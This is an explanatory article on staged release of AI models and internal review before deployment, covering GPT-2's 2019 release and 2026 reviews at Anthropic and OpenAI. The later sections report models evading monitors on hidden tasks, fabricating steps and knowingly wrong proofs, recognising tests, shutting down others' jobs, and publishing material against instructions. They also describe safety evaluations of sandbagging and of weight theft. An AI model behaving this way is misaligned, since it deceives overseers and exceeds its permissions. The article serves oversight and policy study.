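# Staged release of AI models and internal review before publication

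## What it means to release an AI model, and how much can be held back

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, with time between them for the developer to find and fix problems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the term in 2019 to describe how it released the language model GPT-2, and other AI companies have since adopted it. In a related practice, publication review, a company decides whether, when and in what form its staff may publish a research paper.

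Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it, either on a website or by downloading it. It is different from publishing research, which means making results public in a paper, report or post, and companies often do one without the other.

### What there is to share

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it on a huge amount of text, images or other data and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Anyone who has the weights, code to run them and enough computing power can use the model.

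In 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 people to work out what "open" should mean for AI models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) reports the result, which divides a model into datasets, code and weights. Each of these divides further, so a company might share the code that runs a model but not the code that trained it, or the finished weights but not the snapshots saved during training. A product such as a chatbot also includes the chat window, standing instructions to the model, filters that block some requests, and logs of what users do.

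Companies release different combinations of these parts. Any customer can pay to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic has not disclosed its size, design, training data or training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI. Most models labeled "open source" come with the weights but without the training data or source code, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), so "open-weight" is the more accurate name.

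### From fully closed to fully open

The usual framework for these choices comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, arranged systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels.

- A fully closed system has no outside users, and outsiders may not even know it exists. Google's image generator Imagen was closed in this way when Google announced it. The developer keeps complete control, including over which sample outputs the public sees.
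- Gradual or staged release is the next level, with GPT-2 as the example. The developer controls the timing and whatever it has not yet let go.
- Hosted access means that people use the model through an app or site that the developer runs, as with the image generator Midjourney. They can type a request and get a result, and usually little else. The developer can change or close the service.
- Access through an application programming interface, or API, lets other people's software send requests to the model. OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way in 2020. The developer can track accounts, cap the number of requests and cut users off.
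- A downloadable model, such as Meta's OPT-175B, runs on the user's own hardware. The developer can still choose whom to send the file to and may withhold other components, but it can barely monitor use, and users can disable the filters.
- A fully open system comes with everything, training data included. GPT-J, from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, is one. The developer keeps no technical control at all.

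Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it is a schedule, while the other five levels are states. GPT-2, for example, went through staged release and ended up downloadable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale of seven levels but leaves staged release off it, listing it instead among ways of reducing risk. The report also gives fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task) through an API its own level. Solaiman had counted BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research community, as fully open. The report places it one step short of that because its licence restricts use, so how open a model is depends partly on whether legal limits count.

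The scale also doesn't specify who gets access, which Solaiman treats as a separate choice. A developer can offer an API to everyone or only to twenty approved laboratories, and can restrict who downloads a model too, though recipients may pass the file on.

A model's place on the gradient also doesn't show how many people can use it. Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running even a reduced-precision version takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, at an upfront cost of about $200,000 before servers, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). A closed model with a good chat interface gives people far less access to the model itself but may reach vastly more of them, including people who would misuse it and lack the skill to run a model themselves.

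### Why a company can close an interface but cannot recall a file

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and users receive only its answers. Because they never hold the weights, they need the developer's cooperation for every request. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what this lets the developer do after release: watch usage, slow it down, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or retire the model. A downloaded copy runs without the developer's cooperation. A site like Hugging Face can take down its own copy, which will stop many casual users, but copies on other people's machines keep working.

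*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) builds a general approach on this difference. Structured access means letting people interact with a model under two kinds of restriction. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be built into the software, for instance as a filter, or applied through a procedure. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could vet its users instead of removing medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Without them, use controls do little, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer had trained it to refuse.

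A weights file is both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool they can use. An interface lets people use the tool without giving them the file, so the developer can limit what they do with it. Shevlane argues that sharing only some of the information is a poor substitute, because no amount of it permits only the good uses. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they shared the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People either could not use it or found replacement code online and could use it fully. Shevlane puts GPT-2 in the same category of selective disclosure, because OpenAI withheld the larger files for a time but could not control how people used the ones it had shared.

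Closing an interface stops future use but does not affect the answers users already have. Some users may have collected enough of those answers to train an imitation of the model, which is one reason developers set quotas.

The obvious objection to structured access is that it leaves a few companies deciding who may use a powerful technology, often while they are selling it. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Shevlane also argues that open release does not share out power in the way people assume, because it lets each user do as they like but gives nobody a say over what others do. The second argument seems right, but the first relies on institutions that mostly did not exist in 2022, and the objection stands without them.

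Outside scrutiny is a partial remedy, and developers can build an interface to allow more or less of it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of access for independent testers. At the middle level, they can fine-tune the model without filters and see both the probabilities it assigns to possible next words and how the developer's safety classifiers respond. Testers are also limited by time, as no leading company appears to have given outside testers more than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice treats as the minimum.

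### Two meanings of "staged release"

In 2019, staged release meant releasing a model in increasing sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained OpenAI's plan to release the smallest version of GPT-2 first, study what people did with it, and use the findings to decide about the larger versions. Today, developers usually give the full model to a few users and then to more, which is how the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines staged release.

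Zach Stein-Perlman writes in the post *Staged release* that the term lost its precise definition once companies began offering their best models only through interfaces. It came to mean starting with a narrow release and using that period to notice and fix issues. A narrow release could involve a weaker version of the model, a small number of users, or a restricted product, such as one without fine-tuning. A company that promises "staged release" has therefore promised rather little unless it specifies which of these it means.

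A developer that releases smaller models first learns about a weaker system, and those findings may not apply to the stronger one. In GPT-2's case, OpenAI also could not take back the model files it released at each step. Starting with a few users lets the developer test the actual model and reverse any step, but a small group of careful partners will not try everything that the public will.

Stein-Perlman doubted that staging mattered much for closed models. New models were rarely much better than existing ones, so there was little sudden change to smooth out, and a company that tested well before release and monitored use well afterwards would hardly need staging. Stein-Perlman also conceded that no company seemed to be doing all of that very well. The argument that new models are rarely much better is weaker now. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which reports the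 model's test results and safeguards, describes a larger jump in capabilities than most earlier releases brought. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

Some developers stage by type of access instead. One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested releasing research papers and the general design first, then an API, then the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot did something close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model reached Moonshot's API on 23 October 2026 with a promise of full weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on 5 November. The planned gap of twelve days left little time to learn from the API release, and fixing the date in advance suggests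 that Moonshot did not expect to learn anything that would change its mind.

Developers can release models from the same family in different ways. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes three versions, of which the smallest is freely downloadable, the middle one is available under a license and the largest has a waitlist.

### Releasing a model and publishing research

Discussions of openness often conflate these two decisions, partly because AI researchers long treated a trained model as another research output to post alongside the paper. Shevlane criticized the debate on "publication norms" for considering only which information to share or conceal, and so overlooking the option of letting people use a model without giving them a copy.

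A developer can document a model in detail while restricting access to it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a long system card, its first for a model it was not making generally available, and released the model only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 is close to the reverse, since it is widely available but Anthropic has published very little about how it built the model.

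Publishing a method can undo the effect of withholding a model, although reproducing the model takes time and money. By late 2019, OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released its smaller versions, and it acknowledged in its report that the largest version would not stay secret because capable people could reproduce it.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, and it does not count as release or publication. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, before any outside partner did.

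### Why companies hold back

Companies most readily cite misuse as their reason for holding back a model. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news and impersonate others in email, and Anthropic feared that attackers would use Claude Mythos Preview to break into computers. Companies also worry about damage that nobody intends. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not harm the company's own infrastructure.

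Other motives have less to do with safety. Companies withhold training code and technical detail to keep competitors from copying them, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that some observers suspect companies became secretive just as models became worth money. Reputation is another motive. Meta withdrew the public demonstration of its science model Galactica within three days, after critics pointed out that it could generate disinformation. Concern for reputation can also affect research, and Solaiman warns that conflicts of interest can leave a company's internal critics unable to publish their findings.

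Laws on copyright, consent or privacy can hold back a dataset, and governments can hold back a model. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that in late June 2026 OpenAI announced that the US government had asked it to stagger the release of its newest model to allow for safety evaluations. A company may also limit a release because it lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone at once. The developers of Celer 2.6 list "infrastructure readiness" alongside safety among the factors that set the pace of their rollout.

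Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart. A company with a waitlist may be short of processors or afraid of hackers, and it may well be both. Shevlane notes that OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 served both commercial and safety purposes. Asking a company what would have to change before giving more people access is more useful than asking about its motives.

Whatever the motive, the developer can reverse less with each wider release. Not every model goes through all four stages, and many stop before the last.

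| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff and systems | Almost everything: it can retrain the model, switch it off or never release it | Harm the model has already caused |
| Limited release | Chosen or vetted outsiders | Each user's access, the safeguards, the decision to go further | What those users have already learned or made |
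| General access | Any customer | Individual accounts, usage limits, filters, the whole service | Answers already given, and imitations trained on them |
| Open weights | Anyone with the file and the hardware | Its own hosted service and its plans for later models | Any copy that someone has downloaded |

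## GPT-2 in 2019, the first staged release

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It has 1.5 billion weights (parameters), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and could write several paragraphs of mostly coherent text. OpenAI announced it in a blog post on 14 February 2019 but withheld most of it.

### What OpenAI withheld, and why

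OpenAI released a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model with the announcement. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset of 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing.

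OpenAI had little evidence for the list. It showed that the model wrote well, though a good sample took a few tries and the model sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. The closest OpenAI came to demonstrating misuse was a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which could write a review to match a chosen star rating.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organizations would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems. Other laboratories had kept work private before, but according to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major laboratory was known to have given safety as the reason.

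### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it added a plan to the post to release larger versions step by step, which it called "staged release".

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a first detection study |
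| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model-sharing agreement for other organizations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A model for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older articles use those figures.)

OpenAI wanted the intervals between releases for three kinds of work. It watched for misuse of the model sizes already public, gave outside partners the larger versions to study under agreements, and worked with others on ways to detect generated text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large AI models, adds a vaguer purpose, which was to let society get used to such models.

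OpenAI had four research partners by August, according to its *GPT-2* follow-up post. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested the model for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after fine-tuning.

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others would replicate the model, what misuse had turned up and how much demand there was for good uses. It did not publish a threshold for any of these. In August it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to release the last version, but it did not say how serious either would have to be.

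OpenAI also chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly so that testers can share unflattering results without worrying about losing access.

### What the research found

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues gathered the findings in a report published with the August release and revised it in November. The main numbers are in OpenAI's posts.

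Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, the Cornell partners, asked people to judge news articles. In one group, 72 percent found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the samples and picked which to show, as a disinformation operation might, so the result is better evidence of what the model could do with a human editor than of what it would do unattended.

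The Cornell team later compared model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2* post of November 2019. OpenAI treated the small gain from the 774-million model to the full one as a reason to release the full model. But if believable text was the danger, OpenAI had already released most of that danger in August with the 774-million model.

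OpenAI trained a classifier to tell the full model's text from ordinary web pages, and it caught about 95 percent of the generated text. But in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy. Such high accuracy is needed because people write so much. On a site with a million human posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of them would flag 50,000 a day, while one that wrongly flags 0.1 percent would flag 1,000.

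Detection accuracy also depended heavily on the settings used to generate text, and it fell when the language model had been fine-tuned. Text from larger models was harder to detect, but training a detector on that text made it more reliable. OpenAI said that releasing the full model would help with detection, and gave this as a reason for the release. It acknowledged that publishing the detector would also help people evade it.

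The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got propaganda for each ideology, which showed that misuse was possible. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while noting that it could not know of every threat.

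### The copies

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It did not list them, and said such conversations were difficult because they touched on proprietary systems. Two attempts by students are public and had different outcomes.

Connor Leahy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using computing power that Google gave researchers for free, plus about 200 hours of work and €600–800 of cloud services. He announced that he would release it on 1 July 2019 and asked readers to talk him out of it. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong forum post named after Leahy's own essay, collects what followed. Three OpenAI staff spent an hour with him without changing his mind, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, persuaded him to keep the model back. Shlegeris's argument, which had little to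 do with GPT-2, was that someone will eventually build something truly dangerous, and by then researchers need the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written in favor of release.

The copy was also weak. In *Addendum*, Leahy reports that its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 43.79 on one standard test, against GPT-2's 18.67, and 109.47 on another, against 8.63. He doubted it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released. His restraint may have mattered as a precedent, but it probably prevented very little harm.

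Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language models, did publish their copy, on 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains that they adapted code from a similar model called Grover, used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and matched GPT-2 fairly closely on most tests. They reasoned that plenty of others could do the same, and that large language models were the best tool for detecting text written by such models. They tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and failed, although Leahy had been given an hour-long call.

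OpenAI had withheld its dataset too, so the Brown students built their own. People were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

Several established groups followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington initially held back the larger versions of their model Grover and studied how to detect its output. Hugging Face built a chatbot on GPT-2 and decided not to release the large version. The startup AI21 Labs released its text generator only in a size that was already public elsewhere. But by November others had released models larger than GPT-2, so OpenAI's schedule offered little protection. OpenAI completed the last stage anyway, to give developers of future models "a test case of a full staged release process".

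### The dispute

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the model's dangers. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* reports that François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, and others called the announcement fearmongering and a publicity stunt. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, joked that every new human can spread fake news too, so perhaps people should stop having babies.

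OpenAI's handling of the press made this worse. It briefed selected journalists under embargo, and many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. EFF, a digital-rights group, made the same objection. According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, OpenAI said it had never meant to claim that it knew this model was dangerous. It said it could not be sure the model wasn't, and that it was worried about text generators in general. That is a much weaker claim than the one in the headlines, and weaker than Anthropic's case for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, which people often compare to GPT-2.

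The complaint about access is stronger, because outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's results without the model, and training a replacement took money that universities seldom had. The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), which reproduces a Verge article, quotes Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia, who said that academics were at "a big disadvantage" and responded on Twitter with "Malicious BS." Other critics argued that openness matters most for research that might do harm, because more people can then work on defenses.

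That argument comes from computer security, where publishing a flaw lets the software's maker fix it. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* uses the GPT-2 debate to illustrate how much AI researchers had borrowed from that field. The argument applies well to detectors, which improved with access to larger models. It applies less well to readers, because there is no equivalent of a software patch to stop people from believing a plausible article.

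OpenAI answered that the particular model mattered less than the practice. Jack Clark, then its policy director, said the company wanted a conversation about how to assess such risks, and who should do it, before the stakes rose. Some people outside the company agreed. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that developers had to consider misuse before releasing anything. A writer for Lawfare credited OpenAI with explaining what it was withholding and thought that sharing with trusted partners reduced the usual advantage of large institutions, but wanted future developers to weigh a wider range of harms.

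### What the case can show

OpenAI's monitoring found little misuse, which could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The monitoring cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February 2019. Most of the monitoring also took place before any full-size version was public, so the finding applies mainly to smaller versions.

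What happened after the full release in November is more informative. Anyone could then download the model, so if the delay had been holding back serious harm, that harm should have appeared unless the preparations had dealt with it. The preparations don't look strong enough for that, since the detector fell short of OpenAI's own standard. Yet Clark (2024) writes in *Import AI 375* that the predicted misuses did arrive, but mostly much later and with much better systems. Easy-to-use products such as ChatGPT mattered greatly, since few would-be abusers had the skills of an AI laboratory. The most disruptive use was producing low-grade content to make money, which OpenAI had not listed. The more likely explanation is therefore that GPT-2 itself posed little danger.

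Clark also suspects that withholding the model backfired, because people rushed to build equivalents and prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown students' subtitle, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", fits that. Grover fits less well, because its developers also withheld their larger versions. The Brown students put a full-size copy online in August, so OpenAI delayed public access to such a model by about six months. Clark roughly estimates that training GPT-2 cost up to $100,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024, and no release policy can restrict access for long when training costs fall that much.

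Clark publicly defended the decision in 2019, so these criticisms carry some weight. The same essay uses GPT-2 to warn against licensing and other strict AI regulation, which is a reason to be a little careful with the lesson it draws.

As a trial of staged release, the GPT-2 case showed that a developer could share a model with outside researchers under an agreement, delay a release without stopping research, and persuade some competitors to do the same. It did not test whether any of this would work for a model that was clearly dangerous and worth a lot of money.

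### From sizes to users

OpenAI released GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, differently. In 2020 it offered the model only through an API, at first to applicants it had accepted, and staged the release by controlling how many people it admitted.

Under the new arrangement, OpenAI no longer had to judge a large model by a small one, and it could see what users were doing. With GPT-2, it had relied partly on what it called "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses". Researchers who wanted to examine the weights were worse off, because the new arrangement had no final stage in which OpenAI would release them to everyone.

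Releasing a model to one group of users at a time depends on keeping its weights from leaking. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service first and release the weights later, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

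## Review before a company's own staff use a new model

A company's own staff are usually the first to use its new model. This mattered little when models only answered questions, because an employee could ignore a bad answer. Companies now run their newest models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on computers that may hold the company's code, research and passwords. A model with that access can do damage before any customer has used it.

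Companies also give internal models unusually sensitive work. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), this work includes AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's systems for building and running models. A model that does this work badly, or sabotages it, could leave hard-to-trace flaws in its successors. Unreleased models can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) attributes this and other incidents to unreleased models.

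### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot, or saved version, was ready. Early snapshots could therefore work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and take some actions without asking permission.

Anthropic made its staff wait for an alignment review before using Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not done with earlier models, according to the system card. The model's capabilities had improved so much during training that Anthropic worried a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might act against the company from inside its own systems. Anthropic later withheld the model from general access.

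Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its agentic tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it. People from the teams for alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

Some assessments looked at how the model behaved. An automated auditor put it through simulated situations, and the team also tested a version altered to suppress the model's awareness of being in a test. The team then ran the model on a week of real requests staff had made to coding agents, and checked the results with a monitor. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

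The team also assessed what a misaligned model could do without being caught or stopped. They checked how well the model could evade safeguards, whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and how much reasoning it could do without writing it down.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it revealed malicious instructions to the user instead of acting on them. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out or submitted proofs that it knew were wrong. Anthropic's research leaders reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February 2026.

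### What the tests missed

The review did not catch the worst behavior. Anthropic later reported a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it shut down everyone else's similar jobs. Another version posted an internal user's code-related material on a public site, which the user had not wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first deployed them, and wrote that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent".

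Anthropic called the review a coarse check and gave several reasons why the review missed problems. The automated auditor could not convincingly imitate the very long working sessions in which the problems appeared. The worst behaviors were also rare, so finding them would have taken many more transcripts, and a one-day limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Anthropic could fix some of this with more time and a rehearsal on an earlier snapshot. The limits of a small test group are harder to overcome, because giving the whole company access would defeat the purpose of the review.

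On tests that separated a model's inclinations from its abilities, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used, including the early ones, appeared less risky than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. The added danger came from the new model's greater abilities and the harder work that staff gave it. Reviewers who only check whether a model behaves better than the last one could therefore approve a more dangerous model.

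Another weakness of tests is that a model may behave differently when it detects one. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview had considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. The company thought this rate was low enough that it still understood the model reasonably well. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) are more pessimistic. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, they argue that testing before deployment remains necessary but cannot be the main method of control, and that companies should rely more on deploying in stages, monitoring live use and repeatedly renewing a model's permission to operate.

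OpenAI came to a similar view after trouble with a model it had built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model kept looking for ways around restrictions when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. In one case the model had instructions to share its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it posted them to a public code repository, in effect publishing research without anyone's approval. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and went on to use it in their own entries to a public contest.

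OpenAI paused internal access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to follow its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that watches a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. This is decent evidence that OpenAI fixed the failures it knew about, but much weaker evidence about new failures, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the same incidents it had designed them around.

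### Longer delays

By November 2026 Anthropic was restricting new models for longer than a day. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model. Some staff could use it while Anthropic continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. This partly addresses the problem from February, because the company can learn from real use before everyone has access.

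Anthropic also announced a trial in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. Because the wait restricts only one use of the model, it does not by itself keep a risky model off the company's computers.

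The trial is a small version of a waiting period that Amodei (2026) wants governments to require. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and a government agency could extend it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how long these waits would delay automation. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The proposed legal minimum would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are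 medians of very wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones.

(Anthropic also delayed its next pretraining run, the first and largest phase of training, by six weeks. CyberScoop describes this as a delay to a release. Lifland's estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues.)

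*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes a stricter proposal: staff could use a new model only for safety testing until a fixed period had passed, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so that the auditor could confirm when the period began and which version the company had tested. Training could continue during this period. annawang argues that blocking it too would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

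A fixed minimum test period would stop a company from cutting tests short because a competitor was about to release something. But Anthropic and OpenAI found their most worrying failures when staff used the models for real work, and longer testing without such use might not have revealed them. The best arrangement is probably a minimum test period followed by limited, closely monitored use. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried parts of this, but on schedules they set themselves.

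### What other companies' rules require

Under its frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the more serious "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to deploy the model.

OpenAI's more recent documents focus more on what happens inside the company. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a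 method that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. This would put a checkpoint before internal use begins. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI described this as a goal to work towards.

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to extend safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments. The change covers models that reach its thresholds for advanced machine-learning research, because it thinks those models could be dangerous even without an external launch.

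Rules of this kind depend on a company choosing the right threshold and noticing when a model reaches it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but early versions still caused dozens of incidents. Anthropic reviewed the model before internal use because staff were worried by what they saw in training. Relying on staff concern worked reasonably well in this case, but would be unwise at a company under more commercial pressure or with less worried staff.

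### What outsiders find out

Anthropic published its account of the review on 7 April 2026, six weeks after staff started using the model. Its safety policy requires its regular risk reports to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The company therefore decides whether the public hears about a model that only its staff can use.

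*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* says companies have no standard procedure for reporting on models they use internally, and calls for them to report specific information about these models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send a state agency summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law exempts those summaries from public-records requests, so they are more useful to the state than to outside researchers.

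*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans and results before and during testing. The comparison is imperfect because drug trials involve patients from the start, while most internal AI use does not put the public at direct risk. But regulators see a drug when people know least about its dangers, and AI companies mostly keep the equivalent stage of a model's development private.

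Amodei's proposed legislation would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. They would also have to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture on these terms, according to CyberScoop. Such access seems more useful than a written report alone, because an evaluator inside the company can check whether staff follow the procedures the report describes.

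### Keeping the strongest models inside for good

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. One option under discussion is to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. Some insiders think researchers can solve the control problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common each view is.

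OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That leaves open what it would do with the models before release. Anthropic addressed the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility began in training and included how its own staff used models, and that it might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt its own interests.

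The best argument for keeping a model inside the company is that it greatly reduces public misuse. Criminals can't get help with an attack from a model without access to it, and the company doesn't have to rely on filters that a determined user may get around. Employees could still misuse the model, and someone could steal the weights, but far fewer people would have the opportunity. The company could also share some of the benefits through specialized products for science or business without giving customers the full model.

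The drawbacks are harder to measure. A public release lets many people find faults, and companies often fix problems once they become visible. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that internal use lacks this pressure, although decisions about internal use shape the models the public later gets. Embedded evaluators could replace only some of the public scrutiny.

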